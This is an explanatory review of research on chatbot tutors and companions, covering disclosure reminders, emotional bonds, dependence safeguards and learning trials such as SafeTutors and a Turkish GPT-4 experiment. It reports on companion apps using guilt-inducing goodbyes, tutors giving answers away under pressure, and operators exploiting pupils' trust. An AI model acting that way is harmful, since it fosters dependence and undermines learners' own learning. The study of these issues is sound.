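Disclosure laws in states such as New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticized such rules in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their three-part argument.

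First, they argue that most people who seek out a companion already know it isn't human and become attached anyway. The teenagers Namvarpour and colleagues studied on Reddit fit this description.

Second, a reminder could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, and confiding can lead to attachment. Interviews in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) support the first claim. One autistic participant, used to being judged for oversharing, felt safer telling certain things to an AI. Nguyen and colleagues saw something like the second in the chats they studied, where users expressed dependency after sharing their problems and receiving support.

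Third, a reminder may hurt someone who feels that only a chatbot supports her, because being told that nobody is there may make her feel lonelier. One user in the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied was already "really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was no one else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most that a reminder could lead a suicidal user to think of joining the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that a young person who died by suicide had expressed in a final message.

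The first two parts are hard to combine. If users already know that they are talking to a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. A reminder might still bring the thought to mind as they decide what to say, but none of the studies cited here tested that. In the robot experiments, disclosure left children's closeness to the robot unchanged or reduced it, which is evidence against the claim that disclosure strengthens attachment. But the third part is most convincing for lonely people in the middle of a painful conversation, and the children in those experiments were not in that situation.

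Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders. They think the risk depends on the subject, so a reminder may do less harm in a lighter conversation than in an intense one. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect dependence and which wording works best. A reminder on a fixed schedule appears regardless of what the user has just written. It could appear while a pupil is solving a quadratic equation, when it would do no harm, or just after she has written that nobody at school likes her.

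Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) propose a different remedy in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*. They borrow from sociology the idea that people depend more on a source of support when they have fewer alternatives. By this reasoning, a chatbot could reduce dependence by helping users make friends or find local groups. This proposal is also untested, but unlike a reminder, it addresses users' lack of company.

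### Which cues a tutor could drop

Researchers could find out which cues matter by changing them one at a time. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists separate edits they could test, including removing expressions of care, removing hints of future conversations, and adding a statement that the system is an AI. For now, anyone designing a tutor has to rely on experiments that changed several cues together.

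The promises are the easiest to give up. "I've got your back no matter what happens" doesn't help a pupil with her group project, and the tutor can't keep that promise if the school switches it off in June. The tutor can also stop claiming feelings, such as being proud of her or hating what happened, because these claims are false.

Dropping these phrases would probably make pupils feel less close to the tutor and like it a little less. But a chatbot that acts like a friend may not reduce loneliness much anyway. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial of 296 first-semester university students, in which chatting with a supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. The trial didn't include a plain chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much the friendly manner contributed.

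Less closeness may still have a drawback. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* covers an experiment in which a chatbot with high emotional intelligence improved people's psychological well-being but lowered their social well-being. Feeling close to the chatbot helped to explain both effects. A tutor that creates less closeness might comfort a pupil less when she is upset, but leave her more inclined to see her friends.

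Sympathetic sentences such as "That sounds frustrating" are worth keeping because they describe the pupil's situation rather than the machine. The transparent chatbot also told the pupil that it made sense to feel left out. There is some evidence that rapport helps pupils learn, so removing these sentences too would pose a greater risk to learning while making a tutor only slightly more honest.

Whether a chatbot should say "I" is harder to decide. England's standards for AI products in schools rule out "I think", but that phrase doesn't claim any affection for the pupil. Kim and colleagues did not test the use of "I" separately, and avoiding the word can produce stiff sentences, which might have made the transparent chatbot less appealing.

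A teacher could explain at the start of the course that the chatbot tutor has no feelings and cannot be hurt or miss anyone. The tutor should answer honestly whenever a pupil asks about this, but it doesn't need to repeat it just after the pupil has confided something painful.

Neither chatbot in the experiment asked what the pupil's ideas were, although one told her that they mattered and the other implied that they were valuable. A chatbot tutor could tell her that being ignored is frustrating, ask what she had suggested, and help her explain it more clearly. Then it could ask which classmate would be easiest to approach first.

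## Tutors and student companions built to form a bond

Some researchers want to build systems that get to know a learner over weeks or months, because people often learn better from someone they like and trust. A tutor designed not to form a bond would protect pupils from dependence, but if these researchers are right, it might also teach them less.

### Why a relationship might help

The idea is older than language models. In 2005, Bickmore and Picard's *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* described relational agents, computer systems designed to build lasting social and emotional relationships with their users. Bickmore and Picard asked 101 people to use an exercise program every day for a month. Some had an animated character with social skills, and others had an equivalent character that kept to the task. Even after four weeks, people liked, respected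 and trusted the relational character more, and were keener to continue working with it. These results concern people's opinions of the character, not how much they exercised.

Bickmore and Picard wanted a long trial because people can find a character charming at first and annoying later. Their example was Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, which kept interrupting busy people with useless advice.

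Their argument about education came from research on people. Primary school pupils who feel connected to their teacher and classmates engage more in lessons, and friends who work together learn more than acquaintances do. Friends make suggestions more readily, and they support and criticize each other more. In one experiment, they also worked on the task longer and remembered more of it afterwards.

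Rapport might help a pupil with a chatbot tutor in similar ways. She may stick with a hard problem because she enjoys working with the tutor. She may admit that she has not understood fractions since last year, which is information the tutor needs to help her. She may also ask for a hint early, before she gives up and copies the answer. A chatbot has some of these advantages even without a bond, since no person is there to think less of her. But the finding about friends suggests that a tutor which only praises would lack half of what makes a friend useful.

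Bickmore and Picard also suggested that relational agents could work as salespeople who build relationships with clients. According to the theory of persuasion they cite, liking and trusting a source sways people mainly on decisions that matter little to them. A pupil who trusts her AI tutor and doesn't much care which revision app she uses would therefore be easy to steer towards the one the tutor's operator sells.

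### A storytelling robot in two preschools

In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) looked for links between rapport and learning by analysing conversations between a robot and 17 children aged 4 to 6. The tabletop robot, called Green, had green fur. Most of the children had eight sessions of 10 to 15 minutes over about two months. A person controlled the robot remotely and chose when it would smile or speak, using recordings of a woman's voice raised in pitch to sound like a child's.

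In each session, the robot told a story about a scene on a tablet and then invited the child to tell one. The stories contained words the researchers wanted the children to learn. From the fifth session, 12 of the children heard stories matched to their language level, and the other five heard unmatched stories.

The researchers measured three things:

- Vocabulary: the child heard a word and pointed to one of four pictures.
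- Copying: the researchers checked how much of the robot's wording turned up in the child's own stories.
- Rapport: they calculated language style matching, which is how similarly two speakers use small grammatical words such as "the" and "but". People who get on well tend to match each other more closely.

Children copied the robot more as the weeks went by, and those who copied more of its phrases scored higher on the final vocabulary test. Children whose style matched the robot's more closely were also more likely to reuse its words in their stories. Stories at the right level increased both copying and style matching.

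These results link rapport to copying and copying to vocabulary, but they don't show that rapport improved vocabulary. A child who was already good at language might do well on all three measures, whatever she felt about the robot. The effect of matched stories is better evidence because the researchers assigned children to the two groups at random, but one group had only five members.

In another experiment, which Kory-Westlund and Breazeal cite, children engaged more and learned more words when the robot had a more expressive voice. A researcher writing for MIT Media Lab reports finding similar correlations in older data between children's vocabulary learning and how far they saw the robot as a social being. These findings make a reasonable case that warmth helps small children learn words from a robot, but they may not apply to a fifteen-year-old revising chemistry with a chatbot, whose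 situation is very different.

### What is known about warm chatbot tutors

None of the studies discussed here compared how much pupils learned from a warm language-model tutor and from a plain one. *Designing Ethical Learning for Agentic AI* (Kim, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found moderate effects from AI designed to respond to learners' emotions. The effects varied widely with the kind of support and whether the system worked from text, voice or faces, so they are weak evidence about any particular chatbot.

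A useful trial would keep the explanations identical and change only how warm the tutor is. It would then test pupils some weeks later without the tutor and ask how they felt about losing it. Otherwise, a school could mistake enjoyment for learning, or fail to notice that higher marks came with dependence.

Kim also proposes a design of its own for tutors, which nobody has yet tested on learners. It draws on the Korean philosopher Toegye Yi Hwang (1501–1570), who distinguished moral feelings such as compassion from ordinary ones such as joy and anger, which need regulating. Under this design, a tutor would apply ethical limits before composing an emotional reply, check the reply, adjust it to the relationship and behave consistently over time. The most practical point is that when a tutor starts a conversation about a pupil's mood unexpectedly, she has had no chance to say beforehand that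 she would rather not discuss it.

The closest recent test of a bond is a randomized trial with distressed university students, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, which concerned anxiety rather than schoolwork. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks ended with lower anxiety scores than students in face-to-face group therapy. Those who felt more of an alliance with the AI used it more, and the alliance was linked with improvement through that greater use. Bickmore and Picard had pointed to the same pattern between clients and human therapists. But researchers cannot assign students to feel an alliance, and students who are getting better may feel more of one with whatever seems to be helping. The investigators, quoted by Psychiatric News, think such a system is best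 suited to early support or to use alongside other care.

### Six weeks with a well-being companion

Flourish, the app that did not try to stop users from leaving in the audit of how apps respond to goodbyes, has also been tested with students. *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports a trial with 486 undergraduates at two US universities and a community college. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly gave half of them the app for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list.

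The app is built around a chatbot called Sunnie. A student says how she feels, talks it over with Sunnie, and gets a suggested activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. The app also awards badges, counts streaks and sends a weekly summary. Its designers say they want it to encourage action and contact with other people, instead of endless conversation with the chatbot.

Students were asked to use it at least twice a week, and 43% did so throughout. Most spent between 5 and 20 minutes a week on it.

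Both groups became less lonely during the term, as new students often do, but those with the app improved slightly faster. On a three-question loneliness scale, the gap between the groups grew by about 0.05 points every two weeks, or 0.15 points over the whole trial. Students with the app also gained in positive mood, resilience and their sense of belonging on campus. Their depression, anxiety, stress and confidence in their academic ability did not change significantly.

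Students' sense of belonging improved significantly, but a separate measure of how close they felt to their university did not (P = 0.07). The paper's abstract still lists closeness among the improvements. De Freitas, one of its authors, later cited the trial as a sign that companions can give people a secure base.

The benefits are small, but they are probably real. Eight of the eleven tests in the main table have P values below 0.05, which is more than chance would usually produce. However, the smallest is 0.013, and a standard correction for running eleven tests would leave none of them significant.

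Students on the waiting list knew they had been given nothing, so some of the difference could come from the others expecting to feel better. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas advises it and owns shares. The authors who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

The trial also cannot show that a bond with Sunnie helped students, because they received the conversations, the activities and the badges together. The researchers suspect that the social benefits came partly from what students did with other people. They did not measure dependence. Flourish Science plans to enrol 2,500 students in a larger trial, the *Study of Student Flourishing*, which will compare the app alone with the app plus a human buddy or friend.

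### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

In a two-week trial, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues had first-semester students use a supportive chatbot, write a daily journal entry, or text a fellow student they did not know. UBC Psychology reports that only the students who texted a peer became less lonely.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot, called Sam, to listen, validate feelings and show care, and their analysis found that its messages were more empathetic than those of the human partners. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam, but they were still no less lonely after two weeks.

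Li attributes this to students being unable to give anything back. They expressed much less empathy to Sam than to a human partner, and being useful to someone may help a person feel less alone. Fellow students can also invite each other to a study group or a party. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, while few students kept talking to Sam.

The human pairs had one advantage in the comparison, because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. De Freitas adds that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, which would have made it a poorer companion than those on the market. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, and they had many people to meet at university. The researchers think a chatbot could do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, and they stress that Sam did no harm.

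The chatbots' different roles may explain why this trial and the Flourish trial had different results. Sam was meant to be a friend, while Sunnie suggested things to do with other friends. If contact with people is what reduces loneliness, Sunnie could help a little and Sam not at all. But the comparison groups also differed, and Flourish might have looked less effective if it had been compared with a daily journal instead of a waiting list.

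The human partners did well partly because the researchers had told them to send at least one meaningful message a day. Fisher concludes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people make better companions than bots only if somebody asks them to keep in touch. A school could do that cheaply by pairing pupils to compare notes on their revision. Because a thirteen-year-old can be much less kind than Sam, the school would have to choose the pairs with some care.

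### Is the bond a deception?

A bond that helps a pupil might still be wrong if it rests on a falsehood. Amanda Sharkey, who studies the ethics of robots, raised this objection in *Should we welcome robot teachers?* (2016), arguing that a robot designed to look as though it understands and cares about children necessarily involves some deception. Children might become attached to it and have less contact with people, which could harm their social development. She saw good reasons not to welcome robots as full teachers, and thought robot companions deserved a cautious welcome at best. She accepted that robots might be justified when they give children an educational experience they could not otherwise have.

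One reply is that affection does not require a false belief. The Dutch children who heard from an adult that their robot had no feelings still felt about as close to it. Jill Bennett, who leads a project on student companions at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, takes a similar view. She told UNSW (2026) that a relationship with an AI will always differ from one with a person, and that people who understand what each can offer become "more sophisticated users".

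Knowing the facts may not be enough, however. Bickmore and Picard review experiments in which people responded socially to computers, for instance by liking one that flattered them, usually without realizing it. Some of the teenagers on Reddit knew that their chatbot was not real and felt guilty anyway. A company that is honest about what its chatbot is does not lie to its users, but it can still exploit a response that they know to be irrational. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the bond. A tutor that uses a pupil's liking for it to get her through a page of equations still passes Baier's test.

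Defenders can also point out that nobody calls it a betrayal when a tired teacher greets a class with more cheer than she feels. But she usually does care about her pupils, and she has to answer to the school and to parents if she neglects them. When a chatbot says "I care about how you do", nothing backs up the claim unless the operator has arranged for somebody to notice when a pupil is struggling.

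Sharkey's worry about lost human contact depends on what the tutor replaces. A pupil who uses it at eleven at night gives up no human contact, or at most a text to a friend. If a school cuts a teaching assistant because pupils love their chatbot, the tutor replaces a person, and the pupils' bond with it makes the cut easier to defend. Good design cannot prevent this, because the school makes the decision.

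If pupils need to give care as well as receive it, as Li's result suggests, a designer could make the tutor seem to need them, which is how De Freitas thinks some companion apps keep their users. That would make the deception worse. It would be better for the tutor to suggest that a pupil who has just understood ratios explain them to a classmate who hasn't.

### Keeping the warmth and limiting dependence

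In April 2026, Bennett's team launched prototypes of two companions, Tom and Mia, on-screen characters that speak English and Mandarin and are meant to feel like skilled friends. The team developed them with Chinese students at UNSW, who described how language barriers and other difficulties affect their mental health. A student can talk to them when she is upset at night, but also about music or her essay, so they could easily end up as tutors.

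The team wants the pair to disagree with students sometimes. Bennett argues that agreeing with everything people say is bad for their mental health, and that they need some gentle challenge. Research on learning describes friends doing something similar. The researchers also work with clinicians on guardrails against inappropriate remarks, and say that the companions offer short-term support and do not replace a therapist. In UNSW's *AI Insider*, Bennett concedes that chatbots "aren't the answer to everything" and can be annoying. Her group has also made similar characters for people in aged care.

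UNSW's announcement describes no rule for what Tom or Mia should remember, or for what should happen if a student comes back every night. The team is working on more human-sounding voices, which may well comfort homesick students but may also make the characters harder to give up. The project page, fEEL Lab's *陪伴 (péi bàn)* (2026), describes both characters as in testing, so there is no evidence yet on whether they reduce loneliness.

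Another design, described in *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026), is far more explicit about limits. It pairs a companion character called Gumi with a system called Relic that governs what Gumi may remember and say. Verì did not build it for learners, but several of its rules would suit a tutor.

Memory is the most developed part. Gumi may store something personal only if the user asks it to or agrees to the wording. If a user says she is "moving too fast" and has barely slept, Gumi can offer to remember those words and ask about them the next day. If she agrees, it may ask once, and it must drop the subject if she ignores the question. She can correct the wording, pause a whole subject or tell Gumi to forget it. Each memory has an expiry date. A tutor with the same rules could remember all year that a pupil has trouble with minus signs, but forget her parents' argument after a few days unless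 she wanted to talk about it again.

Relic handles signs of dependence separately. If a user seems to be growing too reliant, researchers see a warning, while Gumi receives only new instructions. These tell it to be a little less effusive and start fewer conversations. It must not suggest that the relationship is exclusive or make the user feel guilty for staying away, and it should mention outside support if she raises the subject. Gumi never tells her that she is becoming dependent. This spares her an awkward diagnosis from a chatbot, but the researchers then know something about her that she doesn't. If the user is a child, a teacher or parent would have to talk to her about it.

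The limits apply more to what Gumi says than to what the system collects. Relic can record up to 60 personal characteristics, including attachment anxiety and risk tolerance, and it prompts users with questions about them. Even if the tutor were discreet, an operator that kept such a profile of a pupil would have a lot of power over her.

Verì and an adult acquaintance tried Gumi for about a month. The acquaintance knew that Gumi was an AI but not that the study was testing whether it seemed human, which is odd because Verì argues in the same paper that such research cannot rely on deception. Neither user showed signs of dependence, so the safeguards were never triggered, and the pilot did not test the rules for confirming, correcting and forgetting memories. Verì also ran 180 invented scenarios with scripted replies, which can test the software's logic but not how a chatbot would behave.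 Verì states plainly that none of this establishes safety or effectiveness.

The table sets out how far researchers have tested each of these ideas.

| Design | In a tutor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Keeps personal details only with the pupil's agreement, and for a limited time | Proposed by Verì and partly built; not tried in the pilot |
| No exclusivity | Never claims to understand her better than her friends do | Proposed by Verì; no test of its effect on dependence |
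| No guilt after absence | Welcomes her back without mentioning hurt feelings | Guilt-inducing goodbyes kept adults chatting longer in experiments; no test of whether removing guilt reduces dependence |
| Gentle challenge | Tells her when an argument in her essay is weak | A goal of UNSW's prototypes, which are in testing |
| Encouraging contact with people | Suggests a classmate to work with | Tested only as part of the whole Flourish app; a trial with human buddies is planned |
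| Handover in a crisis | Shows sources of help and alerts a person | Included in Flourish but not tested separately; never triggered in Verì's pilot |

Handover is the hardest of these to get right. In Verì's pilot, a sign of dependence would have suspended Gumi automatically, cutting off a user just when she relied on it most. People who suddenly lost AI companions have often been distressed, so a school should not copy this rule. A teacher could first talk to the pupil, find out what she uses the tutor for in the evenings, and agree with her on who else she could ask. Meanwhile, the tutor could keep helping with her homework. This requires a staff member who has time to read the alerts and whom the pupil trusts enough to answer honestly.

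## Tutors that give the answer away

A pupil is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks her chatbot tutor whether x = 2. A good tutor suggests she put 2 into the equation and check the result, while a worse one tells her that x is 5 and writes out every step. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a correct and clear reply can still be unsafe from a tutor, because it leaves the pupil with nothing to work out.

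A pupil who asks a chatbot tutor for help with an algebra worksheet assumes that the help will teach her something, but a full solution only helps her finish. She may not notice the difference, since the worksheet gets done either way. If the tutor gives her full solutions every evening, she may end up unable to do algebra without it.

The operator of a chatbot tutor abuses pupils' trust if it finds out that they copy answers instead of learning, but changes nothing because quick answers keep them coming back. Giving an answer isn't always an abuse of trust, since a pupil who has already solved an equation loses nothing by checking her result.

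### How SafeTutors tests a tutor

SafeTutors is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models. It sorts the ways a tutor can harm learning into 11 harm dimensions and 48 sub-risks. Some concern the pupil's thinking, such as cognitive offloading, and others concern her habit of checking her own work or the accuracy of what the tutor tells her. A tutor also fails if its reply is impersonal and ignores her effort.

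The researchers took about 500 problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry and turned them into messages that tempt a tutor to teach badly. This produced 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight student messages each. In one conversation, a student working out the price of 15 brown socks first asks for an explanation, then says "Just tell me the answer, please", and finally begs the tutor to solve the whole problem.

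Three language models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5) judged by majority vote whether each reply showed the failure. Two doctoral students with teaching experience also labelled a sample, and the paper reports substantial agreement.

The judges were strict: for single replies, they were told to also count the lack of a diagnostic question as a failure. In chemistry, they found harm to the student's thinking in 66.0% of single replies from one model, Qwen2.5-72B, while a separate count found that it gave away the answer in 37.9%. Many of the failures were therefore milder than giving away the answer.

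### Results on the tutor's relationship with the learner

One of the 11 categories covers the relationship between tutor and learner. It has three sub-risks: presenting the tutor as an authority that nobody needs to check, taking decisions away from the learner, and encouraging her to treat the tutor as a main source of emotional support.

The benchmark's best-known result comes from this category alone, though its wording in the paper's abstract could be read as describing the models' teaching in general. "Pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer ones. Across all 11 categories, the average rise was much smaller, between 6 and 11 percentage points depending on the subject. The table shows only the relationship category and uses simple averages of the published rates, which are about a point higher overall than the paper's own figures.

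| Replies with a relationship failure | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question, average of 11 models | 19% | 22% | 15% |
| Longer conversation, average of 11 models | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| Single question, GPT-5-mini | 9% | 22% | 14% |
| Longer conversation, GPT-5-mini | 93% | 90% | 88% |

The results tables combine the three sub-risks, so they don't show how often tutors encouraged emotional attachment. If the sock conversation is typical, most of the failures probably came from tutors taking over the work. The rise can't be attributed to length alone, because the researchers wrote the longer conversations to increase the pressure step by step. Real pupils may push less hard, although most teachers will have heard pupils say "just tell me the answer".

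Ten of the 11 models were open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, far behind the best models of late 2026. The other was GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The benchmark gives only weak evidence that stronger models teach better. GPT-5-mini did better than the open models on many single questions, but in longer conversations it had the second-highest average failure rate in the relationship category. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one in only 17 of 33 comparisons on single questions. Greater capability makes a model better both at explaining an equation and at solving it for the pupil, but doesn't determine which it will do.

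Accuracy was the only category that clearly improved in the longer conversations, with failures falling from 60.5% to 11.9%. A school that tested these tutors only for wrong answers would have approved many of them.

### A school experiment in Turkey

SafeTutors measures what tutors write but not what pupils learn. The best-known evidence on learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

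The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

The first group practised with their notes and textbook. The second had an ordinary chatbot, instructed to tutor the student but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully". Those two aims conflict when a student types "What is the answer?", which was the most common message. The third group had a guarded tutor, instructed to ask what the student had tried, start with the smallest useful hint and never give the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer and a list of common mistakes.

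| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| Guarded tutor | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (no significant difference) |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better while practising, but then scored about five marks out of 100 lower in the exam than students who had never used AI. Students with the guarded tutor avoided that drop, but learned no more than those with a textbook.

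Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the ordinary chatbot harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods, even though it answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly. Where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly, students scored lower in practice but not clearly lower on the matching exam question. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. Both results suggest that students were copying answers without following them.

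If that is right, better models won't solve the problem. Current models seldom get school mathematics wrong, so a student who copies their answers will hand in nearly perfect homework and may still fail the exam. Her teacher will also have less reason to suspect anything.

The students didn't notice the harm. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. An operator therefore can't defend a tutor by pointing to satisfied pupils, because they might well reject it if they could compare their exam results with everyone else's.

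The guarded tutor differed from the ordinary one in several ways, so the experiment can't prove that the hints made the difference, although the evidence of copying suggests they did. The study also covered one subject in one school, at a time when chatbots were new, and tested students immediately after practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tried only "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026).

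### What later trials found

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in adults after only about ten minutes. In the first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and others solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

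The researchers in that experiment excluded people who could not solve easy fractions, but someone with AI could pass that check by copying, so the AI group may have kept more weak participants. A second experiment with 667 people tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The loss in unaided performance therefore seems real but modest, and the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker. Part of the loss may come from missing ten minutes of practice.

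How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for hints may be more determined to learn.

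A tutor that gives only hints can help only if students use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was set to coach rather than give answers. Nearly everyone tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

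*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports that test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year with a generative AI tutor. It compares this with about 0.10 for similar use of Khan Academy without generative AI, and 0.32 for human tutoring in an analysis of 36 studies. Students who ignore a tutor are unlikely to become dependent on it, but they also learn little from it.

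Asher and colleagues suspected that the problem was waiting for students to ask. They had 400 adults practise writing equations for the lengths of fences and gave them one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt. Some saw only the correct equation, some also got a standard explanation, and some also got an explanation of their own mistake. The rest chatted with a tutor that asked guiding questions and gave the answer only if they were still stuck after six replies.

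Users of the questioning tutor corrected 64% of their errors with its help and later scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the problems they had practised. The researchers had predicted that this tutor would waste people's time. The evidence for the higher scores is weak (P = 0.048), and these users did no better on other kinds of fence problem. They also spent 13 minutes on the session, compared with about seven for everyone else, so the other groups might have caught up with six more minutes of practice.

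People who saw only the correct equation learned about as much as those who read why it was correct, though the second group rated the feedback as more helpful. Showing an answer may therefore do little harm once a learner has made a serious attempt. In another experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found marginally significant gains on a delayed test when AI help was built into exercises that students had to master before moving on.

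### Whether learners notice a tutor's mistakes

Copying is riskier when the answer is wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied how a chatbot's factual errors affect people learning science and mathematics online. Stevens News, from the Stevens Institute of Technology, reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, although they had an incentive to do so and tools for checking. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but few can have worked around them, because learners who encountered errors got only 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

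*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), a follow-up paper by the same team, gives three reasons why learners miss errors: they trust the chatbot too much, they have too much to think about at once, and they want to finish. Most chatbots also sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, so learners miss the clue that a human teacher's hesitation would give.

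Beginners are the most at risk, because checking an answer usually takes the knowledge they are trying to learn. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) describe a pattern in which novices rely too much on automated advice and experts too little. They base this on earlier research on automation, including in aviation, and did not measure it in pupils.

Even a learner who spots a mistake may not become more careful. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students thought less of a tutor after it made an apparent mistake, but they usually excused the mistake or played it down. They responded to human and AI tutors in the same way, so some apparent overtrust in machines may be ordinary politeness towards teachers. The study recorded only ten such incidents.

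AI tutors are making fewer mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM and found five factual errors. They approved 74.4% of the messages without edits. A pupil using an AI tutor alone at home has no adult checking its messages.

Rare errors can also be harder to catch. A pupil who has checked fifty answers and found them all correct will reasonably stop checking. Qadir and Mumtaz cite experiments in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people with no aid.

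The good tutor's reply about 3x + 5 = 20 also helps here, because suggesting that the pupil put her answer into the equation teaches her a check she can later use on the tutor. If it tells her that x is 6, she can put 6 into the equation, get 23 instead of 20, and see that something is wrong. History answers can't be checked this quickly, but a tutor can at least tell her where in her textbook to look.

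### Singapore's Learning Assistant

Singapore's education ministry has put several of these ideas into a tutor for schools. Its Learning Assistant, or LEA, is part of the Student Learning Space, the ministry's online platform. Schoolbag's *Not all AI chatbots are the same*, an article for parents, lists four of its safeguards:

- Teachers switch it on.
- Teachers set a limit on the number of interactions.
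- It does not give direct answers.
- It steers students back to the task when they wander off.

Teachers also supervise its use. In its guidelines, the ministry says students should not use chatbots for emotional support, and directs them to trusted adults and helplines.

The limits make it harder for a pupil to get the answer by persisting, as the student in the sock conversation tried to do, and leave little room for the emotional bond that companion designers want. But if the limit is too low, a pupil may run out of turns just as she begins to understand; the tutor in the fence experiment could give up to eight replies. A pupil who mentions that she is being bullied needs more than a reminder of the lesson, so the design depends on a teacher reading what she wrote. Teachers also control when LEA is available, so a pupil who starts a problem late at night can't use it and may open ChatGPT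 instead.

Schoolbag reports no results, so it is unclear whether pupils learn more with LEA or rely less on other chatbots.

### Do pupils just go elsewhere?

Critics of guarded tutors object that pupils who want an answer will get one from a less restricted chatbot. The guarded tutor would then protect only pupils who didn't need it, while the rest used a system their teachers can't see. The Khanmigo trial lends this some support. According to press coverage listed by EdWorkingPapers, which published a version of the study, students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. The paper's abstract reports low use but doesn't attribute it to withheld answers. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

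Withholding answers doesn't have to be frustrating. In the fence experiment, people with the questioning tutor reported less frustration than those who read explanations, and found the session more interesting. The Turkish students sent more messages to the guarded tutor than to the ordinary chatbot, and more of them over time. But these people had little choice. The adults were taking part in a paid study, and the Turkish students had laptops that opened only the assigned chatbot, with a teacher watching. Neither result shows what tired teenagers would do at home, where they could switch to ChatGPT.

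In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic a learning mode to Claude and Google a guided learning mode to Gemini, which all guide students through problems by asking questions. A student who wants to learn may find such a mode useful, but she can leave it and ask for the answer in the same app. These modes therefore depend on students' self-control, which the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot mostly lacked.

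Schools can reduce pupils' incentive to get answers elsewhere by making copied homework count for less, for example by giving more weight to work done in class. Tutors can also help by showing a solution when hints aren't enough. None of these trials suggests that a pupil must never see a solution, and England's standards for AI products in schools put hints before answers but don't ban answers. If the pupil has tried x = 2, found that it gives 11 and is still stuck after a few hints, the tutor could show her the full working and then ask her to solve 4x + 3 = 19 on her own.

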